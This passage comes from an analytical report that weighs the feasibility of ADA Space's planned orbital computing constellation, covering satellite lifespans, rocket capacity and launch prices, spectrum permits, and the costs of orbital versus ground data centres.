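Other Chinese companies show that such a factory is possible. *Orbital geopolitics*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that researches China, says that the satellite manufacturer for SpaceSail, a planned Chinese internet constellation, can build up to 300 satellites a year. SpaceSail wanted about 650 in orbit by the end of 2025 but had launched a little over 100 when the report appeared. MERICS blames the shortfall on rockets, which were too few and too expensive.

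#### Satellites that wear out before the network is complete

ADA Space designs its satellites to last three to five years. If they last five, nearly all the satellites working at the end of 2034 would have to be launched after the start of 2030. Most of the first 1,000 would have worn out, so ADA Space would need to launch 2,800 in those five years, or 47 a month. If they last three, it would need to launch 78 a month over the last three years. It would then have to keep launching at the same rate to maintain the network.

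Satellites often outlast their design life, which would somewhat reduce the need for replacements. But frequent replacement also allows each new generation to carry better chips, which the training target depends on.

### Rockets

If every Zhuque-2E carried eight of ADA Space's satellites, as in October, the first 1,000 would take about 120 more launches, or one every nine days. The Zhuque-2 family has flown ten times. The October launch came 29 days after the previous one, which Deng presents as a sign that launches are becoming more frequent.

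The rocket can lift 4 tonnes to this kind of orbit, so by weight it could carry ten 400 kg satellites, which would reduce the number of launches to 98. Satellites as powerful as the Libra 32P may well be heavier, which would increase the number again.

In 第一财经's *29天两连发！朱雀二号改进型火箭“一箭十星”发射成功* (2026), Ma Haijing says LandSpace intends to launch very large constellations on the reusable Zhuque-3 rather than the smaller Zhuque-2E, which is meant for fast, flexible small and medium-sized missions.

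#### What Zhuque-3 changes

Zhuque-3 can lift 18.3 tonnes to low Earth orbit according to *Touchdown private Chinese rocket aces landing on 2nd ever flight*, or more than 20 tonnes according to 第一财经. Reaching a near-polar orbit takes more fuel, so the Zhuque-2E carries a third less there. With the same reduction, Zhuque-3 could carry about 12 tonnes, or 30 satellites of 400 kg each. The remaining 980 satellites would then need 33 launches, or 11 a year, provided 30 satellites fit under the nose cone.

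That is a plausible rate for a working reusable rocket. SpaceX made 18 Falcon 9 launches in 2017, two years after first landing the rocket. But a training satellite of 16 to 39 tonnes would be too heavy for a single Zhuque-3 flight to this orbit. Better chips would help here too, because a satellite that needed only 120 kilowatts would weigh about 2.4 to 6 tonnes.

Zhuque-3 first landed its booster, the large lower stage, on 19 August 2026. The first attempt, eight months earlier, had ended in an explosion (Scientific American, 2026). Spaceflight Now reports that videos showed a fire at the booster's base after the landing. The fire matters because a booster saves money only if it can fly again without expensive repairs.

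CGTN's *China's LandSpace targets new Zhuque-3 recovery test in Q2 of 2026* (2026) gives LandSpace's earlier timetable, with a landing test in the second quarter and a first reflight in the fourth. The landing slipped to August, so the reflight could easily slip as well. SpaceX first reflew a booster 15 months after its first landing. If LandSpace takes as long, it will refly a booster around the end of 2027, leaving two years to launch most of the 1,000.

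Star Compute will also have to compete for rockets. The combined target for SpaceSail and the state-owned Guowang network is about 28,000 internet satellites in orbit by 2030, according to MERICS, and LandSpace is already launching for SpaceSail. But ADA Space doesn't depend on LandSpace alone. The state-developed Long March 10B's booster was also recovered, a month before Zhuque-3's.

#### The price of a launch

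Published launch prices in China vary widely. In Yicai Global's *China's Commercial Space Industry Is Facing Bottlenecks, Insiders Say*, a satellite company's executive puts the price at about 150,000 yuan per kilogram, and MERICS uses the same figure. ADA Space reports paying less than half that in 2025. It also cites a forecast by the market research firm Frost & Sullivan that the average price in China will fall to 10,000 yuan per kilogram by 2030.

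| Price | Yuan per kg | Launching a 300 kg satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Executive's figure, 2025 | 150,000 | 45 million yuan |
| ADA Space's average, 2025 | 66,300 | 20 million yuan |
| Forecast for 2030 | 10,000 | 3 million yuan |

The middle figure is the most relevant because it is what ADA Space paid. The forecast probably requires reusable rockets to work well soon.

Launch is a large part of a satellite's cost. If the 112 million yuan that ADA Space paid its main launch supplier in 2025 was all for Group 01, launch cost 9.3 million yuan per satellite, more than half of the average cost.

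### Spectrum, permits and policy

ADA Space says the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies, has approved its filings for 3,156 satellites, including the 2,800. The satellites need radio frequencies to communicate with the ground, while laser links need no ITU filing. The company gets priority over later applicants through the filings, but they aren't evidence that it can build the network.

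Operators can lose part of these rights if they deploy their satellites too slowly. MERICS writes that Guowang and SpaceSail must each have a tenth of their planned satellites in orbit by the end of 2026 to keep their full rights. For Star Compute, a tenth would be 280 satellites. The rule covers only certain frequency bands, and ADA Space has not published its deadlines.

Domestic approvals are further from the target. China's planning agency cleared 60 satellites in February 2025, and 46 of them were still to be launched in May 2026, after the launch of Group 01 and the loss of two satellites in January. The October launch of eight leaves 38, including the five of Group 03. ADA Space plans to apply for 100 more by 2028. If those are approved, it would still have permission for fewer than 200 satellites in all.

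Government policy is generally favourable. In June 2026 Beijing opened a space computing centre that will work on chips, satellite platforms and common software standards, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center Unveiled* (2026). The centre's alliance has 108 prospective members, the same number as Star Compute's partners, but it is a separate body. Common standards would help ADA Space connect satellites from different makers, but would help its competitors just as much. The centre's published programme commits no money to Star Compute.

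### The case for computing in orbit

The best argument for computing in orbit is that satellites can collect more data than they can send to the ground. The Hangzhou government's article on Zhejiang Lab's constellation quotes an estimate that one remote-sensing satellite can produce about 0.1 petabytes (100,000 gigabytes) a day, and that more than 3,000 such satellites will produce 300 petabytes a day in 2032. With 12 minutes of ground contact a day, each satellite would need a link of about 1,100 gigabits a second to send down all its data. Lanta's 400-gigabit-a-second laser could send about a third of it.

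The estimate seems high for an average satellite today, and it comes from people who want to build a computing constellation. If it is roughly right, the inference satellites would have plenty of work. A model with 8 billion parameters would need about 70,000 P of sustained computing power to read every picture, at the earlier estimate of 20,000 trillion operations per 1-gigabyte picture. If satellites sustain a tenth of their rating, they would need a combined rating of 700,000 P, seven times the inference target. But operators would first use small models to discard most of the pictures, so the real need would be much lower.

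Delivering results quickly requires many satellites as well as fast onboard computing. Wang Jian of Zhejiang Lab says in cislunarspace.cn's *China's Space Computing Push* (2026) that with about 1,000 satellites in well-chosen orbits, one could pass over any place on Earth every three minutes. These figures are consistent if each satellite can observe a strip about 400 km wide. Wang also says the goal isn't simply to move data centres into space.

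The dawn-dusk orbit is a problem for the users Weng has in mind, who have no ground network. Near the equator, its satellites are within reach for only about two hours around six in the morning and again around six in the evening. Adding satellites to the same orbit would not help users at other times of day, such as noon.

ADA Space could relay requests through other satellites or put its inference satellites in different orbits. In many of those orbits, the satellites would lose much of the advantage of steady sunlight. The roadmap doesn't include a breakdown of the 2,800 satellites by orbit.

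The argument for doing ordinary computing in orbit is about electricity. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from the University of Virginia, projects that AI will need terawatts of power, which would strain grids on the ground. Satellites with near-continuous sunlight could take some of that load. Their physical separation from data centres on the ground would also be valuable for national security, according to the report. They are unlikely to match the cost of ground computing soon, it concludes, but their strategic value may justify the extra expense.

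### The case against

The savings on electricity are tiny compared with the price of a satellite. A 10-kilowatt computer running for five years uses about 440,000 kilowatt-hours. At half a yuan per kilowatt-hour, plus 30 percent for cooling, the electricity costs about 0.3 million yuan. ADA Space expects to sell its first 100 satellites for an average of 28 million yuan each.

A fairer comparison includes the computer and its share of a building. The ground figures are rough estimates for an eight-GPU H100 server.

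| Cost over five years | On the ground | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2.1 million yuan | Included in the satellite |
| Building, power supply and cooling equipment | 1.0 million yuan | Included in the satellite |
| Electricity | 0.3 million yuan | None |
| Total | 3.4 million yuan | 28 million yuan |

The satellite costs about eight times as much as the ground version, and a Libra 32P probably costs more than the average. If launch makes up half of the price and becomes 85 percent cheaper, as the forecast for 2030 implies, the satellite would still cost about 16 million yuan, nearly five times as much as the ground version. To close the gap, ADA Space would also have to make the satellite itself far cheaper.

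Two technical studies reach similar conclusions. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026), which grew out of work funded by the European Space Agency, finds data centres in space feasible today but not yet competitive on cost. *Orbital Data Centers* is more specific about what would have to change. For general computing sold to users on the ground, it requires all of the following at once:

- low mass per kilowatt
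- little data to move between the satellite and the ground
- processors that are busy most of the time
- a long working life
- very low launch and construction costs

ADA Space's satellites don't yet meet the last two. The study is more favourable to uses where being in orbit itself adds value. Processing satellite pictures is one such use, but training a language model on text from the ground is not. The inference satellites therefore have a better economic case than the training satellites, which account for ten-elevenths of the planned computing power.

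Satellites are also harder to repair. A technician on the ground can replace a failed GPU, while a failure in orbit may disable the satellite's computer for good. Data centres also replace AI chips after several years, so a satellite's short life is less of a disadvantage than it might seem. But data centres keep the building, power supply and cooling system, while an operator replacing a worn-out satellite must also replace its solar panels and radiators and pay for another launch.

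Customers on the ground could also find the service too slow. According to Yicai Global's *Are Orbiting AI Data Centers China's Next Commercial Space Opportunity?*, one complete task took just under two minutes when ADA Space ran Qwen3 on Group 01 in November 2025. The Libra 32P should be much faster than that early demonstration, but a data centre typically starts to answer within seconds.

### Who would pay?

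At 28 million yuan each, 2,800 satellites would cost about 78 billion yuan, not counting replacements. ADA Space's share sale in November raised enough for about 21 satellites. The company sells most of its satellites, so it wouldn't have to raise all the money itself, but it would need to find buyers.

The strongest evidence of demand is the October order book of 114 satellites. If all of them joined the network, Star Compute would have 134 satellites, including the 20 already in orbit. That is almost exactly the number the company has scheduled by the end of 2028, and about an eighth of the 1,000.

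These orders are for satellites, and the buyers still need to earn money from them. ADA Space doesn't report sales of computing time separately. In January 2026 it agreed with a national public-service institution to use the constellation for a cloud platform that helps small companies expand abroad, but it has not published a price or a minimum purchase. An industry source quoted in the same Yicai Global article expects more foreign customers from the Middle East and Southeast Asia, but says companies must first settle how each country's rules apply to the data.

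The most likely source of money on this scale is the Chinese state. MERICS examined 100 Chinese space companies and found that only 24 percent disclosed no state-linked funding. SpaceSail's operator raised 6.7 billion yuan in 2024, partly from state funds. That total would pay for about 240 of ADA Space's satellites. No state body has publicly committed to buying the 2,800.
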